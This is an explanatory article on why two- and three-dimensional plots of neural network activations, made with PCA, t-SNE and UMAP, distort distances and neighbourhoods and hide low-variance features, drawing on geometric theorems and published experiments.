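# What two- and three-dimensional plots of neural network activations hide, and why they are a poor basis for comparing networks or classes of data

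## How hidden activations become a picture

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number per input, called its activation. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and in current networks a single hidden layer can have thousands of units. A list of 4,096 activations is hard to interpret, so researchers reduce each list to two or three numbers, plot every input as a dot, colour the dots and look for groups, gaps and outliers. These plots appear in papers on image classifiers and on large language models (networks that produce text), usually as evidence about what a network has learned.

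This squeezing is called dimensionality reduction. *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (Raghu and Schmidt, 2020) recommends it as a simple and effective first step in exploring data. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) reports that people who study image networks use it to judge how well a layer separates the categories, at different depths or at different moments in training. They then use those judgements to compare the difficulty of datasets or to spot a network that has merely memorised its training examples. Sometimes a plot also reveals subgroups that nobody had labelled, such as red and green peppers within "pepper".

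### From a layer to a table

A unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice replaces negative sums with zero. Training sets the weights and the constants.

The list of numbers that all the units of one layer produce for one input is the activation vector of that input. Stack the activation vectors of n inputs, one per row, and the result is a table with n rows and d columns, where d is the number of units. That table is the layer's representation of those inputs. Here is one with invented numbers, for three photographs and a layer of four units:

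| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Each row is also a point in a space with four dimensions, one per unit, called the full space. Distance there is calculated as it is on paper, by adding up the two rows' squared differences in each column and taking the square root. The cat is 1 away from the dog and 3 away from the truck. A plot of only units 1 and 3 puts the cat and the dog on the same spot. If the plot shows only units 2 and 4, the cat is as far from the truck as from the dog. Researchers use less crude methods than picking two columns, but those methods must also reduce d numbers to two or three.

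A class is a set of inputs that people have given the same label, such as "cat", while a cluster is a set of points that lie closer to each other than to the rest. Clusters need not match classes, and one cluster may contain half a class or parts of several.

With a language model the table gets large, because the model produces an activation vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, ran 64 book passages of 2,048 tokens each through LLaMA-7B and recorded activations at six places in each of its 32 blocks. Each place yields 131,072 rows of 4,096 numbers. Researchers then have to choose what to plot. Ning and colleagues often left out the first token of every passage, because its activation vector has such a large magnitude that it hides any structure in the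 others. For some plots they rescaled all vectors to the same length, and for some they averaged over passages.

The choice of layer also matters. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), a study of true and false statements in three language models, includes a set of plots in which each panel shows the block where the centres of the two classes are farthest apart relative to their spread. The classes still overlap in several panels, even though each shows the most favourable block by this measure. The paper states how the blocks were chosen, but a reader couldn't tell from the plotted points alone.

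### Three ways to flatten the table

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in the full space along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. The plot shows each point's position along the first two or three of these directions. Each plotted coordinate is a fixed weighted sum of the original columns, so PCA is a linear projection. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) plotted several hundred characters they had told Llama 3.3 70B to play along three directions, with one averaged activation vector per row. They interpreted the first direction as similarity to the model's default assistant character. Across the three models they studied, covering 70% of the spread among the characters took between 4 and 19 directions.

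t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) starts from neighbours instead of directions. It converts distances in the full space into a measure of how close a neighbour each point is to every other, and then shifts dots around the page until close neighbours in the full space sit near each other. The horizontal and vertical axes of the result have no meaning of their own.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) is another of these non-linear methods, which are called neighbour embeddings. It first links each point to its nearest neighbours in the full space, then arranges the points in the plot so that linked points are close together. The user sets how many neighbours to link and how tightly the points may pack.

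PCA seems to be the most common method outside machine learning. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which covers biology, chemistry, physics and business, found that simple linear projections were used much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. People also combine the methods. Ning and colleagues used PCA to cut their LLaMA vectors from 4,096 numbers to 512 before making any plots, including the UMAP ones. Advice on reading the results sometimes conflicts. Ning and colleagues preferred UMAP to t-SNE because they thought it kept the large-scale arrangement better, while *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, warns that distances between groups in a UMAP plot are meaningless.

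### An early study of image networks

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues presented *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* at the visual analytics conference VAST in 2016. It was, to their knowledge, the first detailed analysis of what plots of hidden layers can show. They set out to explore how a network's representations of different inputs relate to each other and how its units relate to each other.

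The inputs came from three standard collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object). The authors trained two networks on each collection, a plain one with four hidden layers of 1,000 units and a convolutional one, designed for images, whose units scan small patches. They recorded the activation vectors for 2,000 random test images per collection, ran t-SNE with its default settings and coloured the dots by class. To measure how closely dots of the same class grouped together, they calculated the share of each dot's six nearest neighbours that had the same class as the dot, and averaged these shares.

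In the last hidden layer of the plain network, that share rose from 84% before training to 98% after for MNIST, and from 21% to 67% for SVHN. For SVHN, it reached only 53% in the first hidden layer, but 85% in the more accurate convolutional network. The authors concluded that training pulls the classes apart, that later layers mostly separate them better than earlier ones, and that visual separation goes with accuracy. Dots that sat among those of another colour were often images the network misclassified, such as a 3 that even a person might take for a 5.

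In the same paper, the raw pixels of MNIST already scored 89% with no network involved. Clean groups of colour in a plot can therefore come from the images themselves, and the untrained network had only preserved the separation that was already there. On CIFAR-10, the plot for the convolutional network looked muddled and scored 53%, although the network classified about 79% of the same images correctly. The score is also based on neighbours in the plot, so it measures the layer only indirectly.

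In the best-known finding, each digit class in SVHN split into two clusters. Rauber and colleagues inspected individual dots and found that one cluster held dark digits on light backgrounds and the other held light digits on dark ones. They reasoned that this difference didn't help in recognising digits, so they converted the images to maps of edge strength, in which both kinds look alike, and trained again. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the plain network and 0.65 for the convolutional one, and the paired clusters disappeared. This is much better evidence than the plot alone, because the prediction could have failed. It is not conclusive, because an edge filter also removes colour and shading, and Rauber and colleagues mention earlier work in which contrast normalisation had sometimes helped on the same dataset.

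In the plots of units, each dot stood for one unit, and two dots lay close together if their units' activations rose and fell together, or if one rose as the other fell, across the images. These plots used a different flattening method, multidimensional scaling, which aims to preserve all the distances rather than just the neighbours. On MNIST, the units most useful for recognising an 8 were scattered before training and close together after it. The paper interprets this as a sign that training creates groups of units that work together.

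They warned that projections can contain artefacts. A given outlier may appear with one random start of t-SNE and not with another, and they told users to measure the quality of a projection and discard it if it is poor. But they thought that patterns as striking as the light and dark digits were extremely unlikely to be artefacts. They also thought that clear separation of classes "surely implies an easy classification task", although poor separation does not imply a hard one.

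### A language model example

The same kind of plot now appears in arguments about whether language models have an internal sign of being wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts LLaMA-3-8B's completions of 12,293 unfinished factual sentences into three classes: 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 "associated" hallucinations, where the model follows a strong but misleading link (Barack Obama was born in Chicago), and 7,381 "unassociated" hallucinations, where it produces a plausible city for somebody it has no information about. The paper separates the two kinds of hallucination by cutting the flow of information from the person's name to the rest of the sentence and measuring how much the model's output changes.

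Their t-SNE plot shows the last token's activation vectors at layer 25. They see unassociated hallucinations forming a cluster separate from the correct answers, while associated hallucinations overlap substantially with the correct answers. They conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored information, and carry little information about whether the answer is true.

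Most of the evidence here does not depend on the plot. In the full space at layer 25, the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) was about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations and about 0.2 within each of the other classes. Cheang and colleagues also trained classifiers on last-layer activations to distinguish hallucinations from correct answers. The classifiers scored 0.93 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.69 for associated ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The lower score is poor but better than guessing, whereas someone looking at the overlapping dots could easily conclude that there was no difference. Part of the visible gap probably also arises because Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors into two kinds by how much the name influenced the output.

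### Four readings

People who look at such plots tend to draw the same four inferences from them, often without stating them.

1. Dots that lie near each other stand for inputs that the network represents as similar. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) contains plots of the same maths problems in several languages at each layer of Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The dots group by language near the input and the output and mingle in between, and the authors infer that the middle layers encode meaning that the languages share.

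2. A gap between groups of dots marks a real division. The light and dark house numbers are an example that survived a further test. Even a real gap may have a different cause from the one that the colours suggest, though: in some of the plots of true and false statements from Qwen2.5-7B, the authors of *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* put the visible separation down to wording and not to truth.

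3. A class that looks tight is one that the network represents more tightly. In UMAP plots of the final layers of three language models, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies tight, well-separated clusters with confident predictions and the areas between them with doubtful ones. *Beyond Row-Level Prediction* (2026), which uses t-SNE to compare ways of representing tables of data, cautions that apparent cluster sizes "are not comparable across methods".

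4. Two networks whose pictures differ represent the data differently. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) compares models by how clearly their PCA plots separate differently framed prompts, with a warning to interpret the patterns cautiously. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, went further and turned the picture into a measurement. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics, either by imitation of worked solutions or by rewards for correct answers, and used the distance between average positions on two PCA axes as the amount by which training had shifted the model. On tasks that need little reasoning, the reward-trained copy had moved 36.9 units and the two imitation-trained copies 38.2 and 113.7. Huan and colleagues take this as evidence that training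 by reward better preserves what the model had before, although one of the imitation-trained copies is almost level with it. The comparison also presupposes that a unit of distance on those axes means the same thing for every copy.

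## Why no flat map can keep all distances or all neighbours

All four of those readings assume that positions on the page reflect positions in the full space. Some methods do this better than others, but all face a limit because a plane has too few directions and too little room. Defenders of flat plots accept this. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-developer of UMAP among its 21 authors, compares the plots to microscopes and telescopes, but still says that they typically have to sacrifice information and distort the data.

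A flat map can make two kinds of error about a point's neighbours. False neighbours are near the point only in the plot, and missing neighbours are near it only in the full space.

### Ten classes at equal distances

Three points in a plane can all be at distance 1 from each other, as the corners of an equilateral triangle. A fourth point cannot be at distance 1 from all three, because the only point in the plane equally far from the corners is the triangle's centre, which is 0.58 from each. In three dimensions, a fourth point fits and forms a regular tetrahedron, but a fifth does not. In general, d dimensions hold at most d + 1 equidistant points, a well-known fact that Li and Mossel recall in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026).

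Neural networks come close to this arrangement in practice. Late in training, a classifier's last hidden layer often maps all the training images of one class to nearly the same point, and the class averages end up at equal distances from each other. Researchers call this neural collapse. With ten classes, as in MNIST or CIFAR-10, the averages form a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle or tetrahedron, which needs nine dimensions.

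If the first average has coordinates (1, 0, 0, …), the second (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, every pair is √2 apart. The ten points spread equally around their common centre in nine perpendicular directions. A linear projection onto a plane can show only two of these directions, so it keeps at most 2/9 of the variance, or about 22%.

Every other plane within those nine dimensions also keeps 22%, so no plane is best, and small irregularities in the sample determine which one PCA returns. One possible plot shows three classes in a triangle, at their true distances, and puts the other seven at a single point in the middle. Another spaces all ten evenly around a circle, with adjacent classes at 20% of their true distance and opposite classes at 63%. A reader could wrongly conclude from the first plot that the network confuses seven classes, and from the second that the classes have a circular order.

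Non-linear methods can do better than this. Li and Mossel scattered 100 points around each corner of such a ten-cornered simplex and plotted them with PCA and with t-SNE, as an example of data on which t-SNE succeeds and linear methods fail badly. But no method can make the ten clusters equidistant on the page. If we draw a disc around the centre of each cluster, as wide as the smallest gap between any two centres, the ten discs don't overlap, and they cannot fit into a region less than √10 (about 3.16) disc-widths across. Subtracting half a disc-width at each end, the two farthest centres must be at least 2.16 times as far apart as the two nearest. Any flat picture of these ten classes will therefore make some pairs look more than twice as different as others, although all pairs are equally far apart in the full space.

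### How much room there is

The same kind of counting works for larger numbers of points. Suppose the dots must lie within a disc of radius 1, with no two closer than 1/2. If we centre a small disc of radius 1/4 on each dot, the small discs don't overlap, and they all lie inside a disc of radius 5/4, which has 25 times the area of a small one. So at most 25 dots fit.

With the same minimum separation of 1/2, a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions can hold at least 2^100 points, or about 10^30. If we add points until no more will fit, every place in the ball is within 1/2 of some point, since otherwise another point would fit there. Balls of radius 1/2 around the points therefore cover the whole unit ball. Each has (1/2)^100 of the unit ball's volume, so there must be at least 2^100 of them.

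Li and Mossel's Proposition 1.1 states the consequence for plotting. It concerns n points chosen at random on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, where n is at most 2^d, and any map that places them in a disc of radius B. If g is a quantity that grows with n, however slowly, then with probability approaching 1 as n and d grow, all but a fraction of order 1/g² of the points have another point at least 0.2 away in the full space but at most 3Bg/√n away in the plot.

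Suppose a million points are chosen at random on a unit sphere in 100 dimensions. Two of them are typically about 1.41 apart, and it is nearly certain that no two are closer than 0.2. If the square that encloses their flat plot is divided into 100 × 100 boxes, at most 10,000 points, or 1%, can have a box to themselves. Each of the others shares its box with another point, which is at most 1.4% of the plot's width away.

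The proposition means that almost every dot has another dot very close to it, although no two of the original points were close. This holds for every method of drawing the map. The nearby dot could still be the point's true nearest neighbour, which on such a sphere is also far away. But we cannot treat a short distance on the page as a sign of a short distance in the full space, at least for data that fill many dimensions evenly.

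### Keeping distances approximately

Nobody needs the distances to be exact. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 concerns the number of dimensions that suffice when every distance may be somewhat wrong. For n points and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1/2, there is a map f into a number of dimensions of order log(n)/ε² such that, for every pair of points x and y,

(1 − ε) ‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε) ‖x − y‖².

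The formula does not depend on the original number of dimensions, and a suitably scaled random linear projection is good enough. A standard version guarantees that 12 ln(n)/ε² dimensions are enough to keep all squared distances between n points within a fraction ε of their true values. For 10,000 points, that is 443 dimensions with a tolerance of 50%, and 11,053 with a tolerance of 10%, which is more than many layers have.

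Those figures are sufficient, and for nearly the whole useful range of ε, no map can always manage with far fewer dimensions. In *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, Larsen and Nelson (2016) proved that for some sets of n points, every map, linear or not, needs a number of dimensions of order log(ε²n)/ε².

Their argument also depends on how much room a space has. They constructed an enormous family of point sets, each with many perpendicular unit vectors and many scaled sums of small selections of those vectors. You can tell from the distances which vectors went into which sum. A map that keeps distances within the tolerance preserves this information, so different sets must end up in recognisably different arrangements, and a space with few dimensions doesn't have room for enough of them.

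*The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) settled the exact order of the required dimension, which had remained open at the edge of the range. That order is the smallest of d, n − 1, and log(2 + ε²n)/ε². Jain's map is linear, but the lower bound also covers non-linear maps, so on the hardest data a non-linear map can reduce the required dimension by at most a constant factor compared with a well-chosen linear projection.

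These results concern worst-case data and give growth rates with unspecified constants, so we can't use them to calculate the error in a particular plot of 2,000 images. Users of t-SNE and UMAP can also fairly reply that these methods were never meant to preserve distances.

### Keeping only the neighbours

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, took up that reply. They start from a graph, which here is just a list of the pairs of points that count as neighbours, and ignore all distances in the full space. A plot "α-preserves" the graph if there is some distance r for which

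- neighbours lie less than r apart in the plot, and
- non-neighbours lie at least α · r apart.

If α is 1, a reader can recover the list of neighbours by measuring distances on the plot. If α is 1/2, points that are not neighbours may be as close as half of r. A value of 2 or more is possible only if the graph consists of separate groups in which every point is a neighbour of every other.

The ten equidistant classes pass this test because either all of them count as neighbours or none do, and dots on a single line can show either case. A flat map can fail when one point has many neighbours that are not neighbours of each other. These must lie within r of the shared neighbour and at least α · r from one another. For α = 1/2, this is the disc described above, which has room for at most 25. For α = 1, there is room for only five, because any two of them must form an angle of more than 60° at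 the shared neighbour.

To cover curved and abstract spaces as well as flat ones, Snoeck and colleagues count dimensions by doubling dimension, the smallest d for which 2^d balls of half the radius are always enough to cover a ball. Covering a disc takes more than four half-size discs and no more than eight, so the plane has doubling dimension 3. The first part of their Theorem 8 states that for 82 or more points, all but a fraction 2^(−n/5) of all possible graphs need a doubling dimension of at least

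(ln n − 2 ln 2) / (2 ln(8/α)).

With α = 1, this simplifies to log₂(n/4)/6, which exceeds 3 only when n is larger than 2^20, or 1,048,576. For 10,000 points it is 1.9, so the theorem doesn't rule out two dimensions for plots of the usual size.

Snoeck and colleagues cite an older result about ordinary Euclidean space. Reiterman, Rödl and Šiňajová showed in 1989 that, for n points with n at least 37, all but a fraction 1/n of graphs need at least n/15 dimensions for exact recovery. For these graphs, a plane is already too small at 37 points, where the bound is 2.47. Three dimensions are too few from 46 points on, and 10,000 points would need at least 667. Snoeck and colleagues prove a nearly identical bound, n/15 − 1/4, that covers a still larger share of graphs. Both bounds differ greatly from the one in Theorem 8 because that theorem allows any space in which distances make sense, and most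 such spaces are much less restrictive than a plane.

In the lecture slides *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)*, Verma states the conclusion that any two-dimensional plotting method must fail on almost all datasets. But a method fails in this sense if it gets even one neighbourhood wrong, and a plot with one mistake among 10,000 points would still be very useful. Snoeck and colleagues leave open what fraction of neighbourhoods a plane can preserve. "Almost all" also gives every possible graph equal weight. In a typical graph drawn this way, each point neighbours about half of the others, whereas UMAP and similar methods use short lists of neighbours.

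The limits are weaker when each point has a short list of neighbours. The second part of Theorem 8 covers graphs in which every point has exactly k neighbours, and the required dimension grows at least as fast as log n / log log n. With ten neighbours per point and α = 1, the formula gives more than 3 dimensions only above around 50 million points. In Euclidean space, the n/15 bound no longer applies to such graphs, because on the order of k² log n dimensions are always enough.

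Clusters might be expected to help further, and to some extent they do. Snoeck and colleagues consider points in k groups, where two points in the same group are neighbours with probability p and two points in different groups with probability q. For groups of equal size, the required doubling dimension is, with high probability, at least

[(1 − ξ) ln n + ξ ln(k/2)] / ln(8/α), where ξ = p − q + pq.

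If p is 1, then ξ is 1 and the bound depends only on the number of groups, not on the number of points. Otherwise the dimension still grows with log n, and the paper presents this as a warning that even pronounced clusters don't make neighbourhoods easy to draw. But the growth is extremely slow. With ten groups, p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and α = 1, the bound passes 3 only at about 10^19 points.

The result changes if the plot must show a clear gap between neighbours and non-neighbours. For α above 1 and perfectly connected groups, the bound is ln n / ln(8/(α − 1)). At α = 1.5 it passes 3 above 4,096 points, which is an ordinary size for a plot. Points in the same group have different neighbours outside it, and a plane doesn't have enough room to show all those differences with a clear gap. This is consistent with the finding that t-SNE can separate well-separated clusters, because a plot can show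 the groups correctly and still get the neighbours within each group wrong.

### The objection from intrinsic dimension

The main objection to all of these theorems is that activations come from a trained network and highly structured inputs, so they are neither random graphs nor points scattered over a sphere. Every point on a thread in a room has three coordinates, but the thread runs in only one direction at that point. Similarly, activation vectors with 4,096 coordinates might vary in only a few independent directions around any given point. The number of these directions is the intrinsic dimension. De Bodt and colleagues say that these plotting methods were developed partly because data in many fields appear to have a low intrinsic dimension. If the intrinsic dimension of activations were 2, the theorems might be irrelevant to real plots, and Snoeck and colleagues list data of this kind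 among their open questions.

Researchers usually estimate the intrinsic dimension of the data from distances to near neighbours. The TwoNN method measures the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, T₁, and to its second nearest, T₂. It averages the natural logarithm of T₂/T₁ over the points, and the estimate is one divided by that average. The average is 0.5 in two dimensions and 0.05 in 20 dimensions, where a slightly larger ball contains many more points.

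Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimated the intrinsic dimensionality of a 512-unit layer in each of two networks. Their estimates were 16 for a face recognition network and 19 for a general image network. They then trained a non-linear map to compress the activation vectors to that many dimensions. Accuracy on 100 kinds of object fell from 83.4% to 77.0%, and the rate of correct face matches at a fixed false-alarm rate fell from 71.26% to 59.75%. Even compression to 16 or 19 dimensions therefore lost information, although a better map might have lost less.

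In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues found that the estimated intrinsic dimension tends to rise in the early layers of image networks and fall in the later ones. Language models give similar values. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models with 768 to 2,048 units per layer. In models with more than 3,500 units per layer, *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) finds estimates orders of magnitude below the number of units, with a peak in the middle layers.

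The objection is right that the data seem to occupy far fewer dimensions than there are units, but around 20 is still much more than 2. The packing count from earlier gives room for at least 2^20 points, about a million, in a 20-dimensional ball, compared with 25 in the disc.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested the common estimators of intrinsic dimension on data of known dimension and found that they underestimate it, by more as the true dimension increases. They also note that almost every layer of a network can stretch distances by no more than some fixed factor, and a function with that limit cannot raise the intrinsic dimension. The true value can therefore only stay level or fall from layer to layer, yet the estimates rise in the early layers of image networks and, in Schulte and Rügamer's own measurements, of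 three language models. They conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension even in relative terms.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes how such errors arise. An estimator works from a limited number of separate points instead of a smooth surface. If one coordinate is much more stretched than the rest, the points look like a line and the estimate is 1. We therefore shouldn't take 20 as the true figure for any model. But Schulte and Rügamer document that estimators underestimate high dimensions, which makes a true value of 2 even less likely.

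Even a very low intrinsic dimension would not guarantee a faithful plot, because intrinsic dimension describes the data around each point and leaves out how the clusters are arranged. Under complete neural collapse, for example, each class shrinks to a point, with an intrinsic dimension of zero, but the ten points together still span nine dimensions.

The same thing happens with a single piece, such as the surface of a globe. Its intrinsic dimension is 2, but nobody can flatten it without tearing or overlap. The usual world map cuts the globe along a line through the Pacific, which puts eastern Siberia and Alaska at opposite edges and makes them missing neighbours. Squashing the globe flat avoids the cut but lays one hemisphere on top of the other, which makes places thousands of kilometres apart false neighbours. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, every map of a sphere into a plane that doesn't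 tear it sends at least one pair of opposite points to the same spot.

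## What a PCA plot keeps and what it drops

PCA projects each point straight onto a plane, choosing the plane on which the points are most spread out. Like any linear projection of this kind, it keeps nearby points close together, so most of its errors come from placing distant points close together as well.

### How PCA finds the plane

The first step is to subtract from each column of the table its own average, so that the cloud of points sits around zero. Call the centred table X, with n rows and d columns. The covariance matrix is

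C = XᵀX / n,

a square table with d rows and d columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, which is the average squared deviation from the unit's mean. The other entries record how strongly two units rise and fall together.

Now take any direction in the full space, written as a vector w of length 1. A point's position along it is a weighted sum of the point's coordinates, with the entries of w as weights, and the variance of these positions is wᵀCw. The direction with the largest variance satisfies

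Cw = λw.

Multiplying an eigenvector of the covariance matrix C by C scales it by a factor λ, the eigenvalue, without turning it. The eigenvalue is the variance of the data along that direction. PCA's first component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and its second component, at right angles to the first, is the eigenvector with the second largest.

The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of all the units. The share that the plot keeps, (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d), is called the explained variance. For the invented table of a cat, a dog and a truck, the first component has 93% of the variance and the second has the other 7%. That plot loses nothing, because three points always lie in a plane, but a plot of 2,000 photographs can lose a large share of the variance.

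De Bodt and colleagues note that no linear map to two dimensions keeps more variance than PCA or has a smaller reconstruction error, which is the average squared distance between the points and their projections onto the plane. These two properties are equivalent by Pythagoras' theorem. A point's squared distance from the centre is its squared distance from the centre in the plot plus its squared distance from the plane, so raising one lowers the other.

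Explained variance also equals the sum of squared distances between all pairs of points on the plot, divided by the same sum in the full space. A plot with 30% explained variance therefore keeps 30% of the total squared distance, but the share kept for an individual pair can be anywhere from none to all.

### Real gaps and meaningless overlaps

The distance between two dots on a PCA plot is never greater than the distance between the corresponding points in the full space, just as a shadow cast straight down is never longer than the stick that casts it. If a gap of 5 separates two groups of dots, then in the full space every point in one group is at least 5 away from every point in the other. But groups that overlap on the plot may still be far apart in a direction that the plot leaves out.

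PCA therefore easily produces false neighbours. It produces missing neighbours only under some definitions of "neighbour". Two points within a distance of 1 in the full space are always within 1 on the plot. But if a point's neighbours are its ten nearest points, a true neighbour can drop off the list because other points are closer on the plot.

Two points are at least as far apart in the full activation space as they are in a PCA plot, provided the plot uses the coordinates as PCA returns them. Some programs divide each component by its standard deviation, and then this is no longer guaranteed. Plotting software also often stretches the shorter axis to fill the frame, which makes differences along the second component look bigger than they are. Even a real gap between two clusters can be small compared with the differences within them. The clusters may be 5 apart in the plot while points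 within each differ by 50 in a direction that isn't plotted.

Linearity does not ensure that a PCA plot preserves distances, as the ten equidistant classes show. In *Characterizing out-of-distribution generalization of neural networks*, Cybiński, Płodzień and colleagues (2024) trained 100 copies of a convolutional network to tell apart two phases of a simple quantum system. All of them learned the task, but only five still worked when the researchers added disorder to the system. To find out why, they compared PCA plots of a hidden layer, reasoning that a linear method mostly preserves distances and density, so distances on the plot can stand for distances in the full space. This assumption is safe when the explained variance is high, but even then it holds on average and may fail for a particular pair.

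### Why variance is not importance

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and its last hidden layer varies in three perpendicular directions. The first follows the photograph's brightness and has variance 100. The second follows the animal's size in the frame and has variance 50. In the third, every cat is at +1 and every dog at −1, so the variance is 1 if there are equally many of each. The output depends only on whether the coordinate in the third direction is positive.

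The network never makes a mistake, yet cats and dogs are completely mixed in its PCA plot, which shows brightness and size and explains 150/151, or 99.3%, of the variance. Two cats that differ in brightness are typically about 14 apart, whereas a cat and a dog that match in brightness and size are only 2 apart. Deleting the first direction would change none of the network's answers, but deleting the third would reduce its accuracy to chance.

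Training a network does not rule this out. The next layer multiplies activations by weights, so a zero weight can remove a large variation and a large weight can magnify a small one. PCA is computed from the activations alone, so it does not take those weights into account.

### Two features, one of them invisible

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, produced the same situation in trained networks. In their simplest experiment, each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones, and a plain four-layer network had to output the value of one particular entry and whether the sum of four others was odd. The remaining entries were noise. The first feature is easy because the network only has to copy a number. The second is hard because changing any one of the four entries flips the answer, whatever the other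 three are, and no single weighted sum behaves like that.

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to report an easy feature and a hard feature of its input until it gave both answers perfectly on inputs it had not seen. They then examined the last hidden layer, from which the network calculates both answers the same way, with one weighted sum each. To find how much of the layer's variance a feature accounts for, they predicted every unit's activation from that feature's value alone and compared the predictions with the actual activations. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for around 5%.

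In the plot of the first two components, the points form two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. Both values of the hard feature are scattered through both clusters, so the plot would suggest that the network computes only the easy feature. Lampinen and colleagues also kept only the top components and let the network finish its calculation from those. With two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but it did no better than chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four.

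Tests confirmed that the measured directions affect the network's output. Pushing the activations far enough along the easy feature's direction flipped the easy answer for every input and changed none of the hard answers. A much smaller push along the hard feature's direction was enough to flip every hard answer and leave the easy answers unchanged, though this no longer held when the push was extremely large. The direction missing from the plot therefore controls one of the network's two answers.

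The network has only two outputs, so at most two dimensions of this layer can affect its behaviour, as Lampinen and colleagues point out in the later paper. One flat plot could therefore have shown everything the outputs depend on, but PCA produced a different plane.

Lampinen and colleagues found two main causes of the imbalance. The first is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. In this experiment, the easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, most noticeably while the network was learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The second cause is that a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. To decide whether exactly one of X and Y is true, it can compute "X or Y, but not both", or it can compute "X without Y" and "Y without X"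 and combine them. These methods produce different intermediate patterns in the layer, so the variance connected with the hard feature is spread thinly over many directions. The gap disappeared when they trained on the hard feature first and counted every pattern of the four relevant entries.

More easy features make the problem worse, because each pushes the hard one into a later component. t-SNE did somewhat better than PCA when there was one easy feature, but with enough easy features the hard one became difficult to see in t-SNE plots too. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, features that had to come earlier in the output generally took up more variance.

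A PCA plot can drop the simpler feature, so we can't correct for the omission by assuming that the missing feature is always the complex one. In ResNets (a common type of image network) trained on pictures of single objects, shape accounted for far more of the variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Plain networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off units) and the Adam optimiser were slightly biased towards the hard feature.

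The easy feature on the plot is real and does affect the output, so Lampinen and colleagues do not conclude that such analyses are useless. They worry that the field may study features with strong signals and overlook the rest. Interventions don't fully solve this, because researchers usually use PCA or a similar tool to choose what to intervene on. Similarity measures that depend on variance have the same weakness. A network trained on both features scored as very similar to one trained only on the easy feature.

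The variance a feature takes up can still affect later learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of the layer, with both features strongly predicting the label, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. The experiments also use small networks and artificial tasks in which both features matter equally by design. Lampinen and colleagues note that, on natural photographs, Fel and colleagues found in 2024 that simpler features also tended to matter more to a ResNet's decisions, though complex ones still played a part. Variance may be a better guide to a feature's importance there, but we can't tell from the plot alone when that is so.

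### A few very large coordinates

In language models, a few coordinates of the activation vectors can determine most of what a plot shows. Timkey and van Schijndel reported in 2021 that a few coordinates dominated the cosine similarity between activation vectors in several transformer models.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 units that vary independently. Two have a standard deviation of 100, and the other 4,094 have a standard deviation of 1. The two large units have a variance of 10,000 each, which together is 83% of the total. A two-dimensional PCA plot therefore shows almost exactly those two units and leaves out the other 4,094, despite its high explained variance.

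A unit that is large for only some inputs can dominate a PCA plot. One that is always large does not, because centring removes its average. For example, if a unit has an activation of 1,000 for the first token of each 2,048-token passage and 0 for every other token, its variance is about 488. If the other units vary independently with variance 1, this unit sets the first axis. The plot then has one dot per passage near 1,000, and all the other tokens are packed together near zero because they differ from each other by only a few units. This is why Ning and colleagues often left the first token out of their LLaMA plots.

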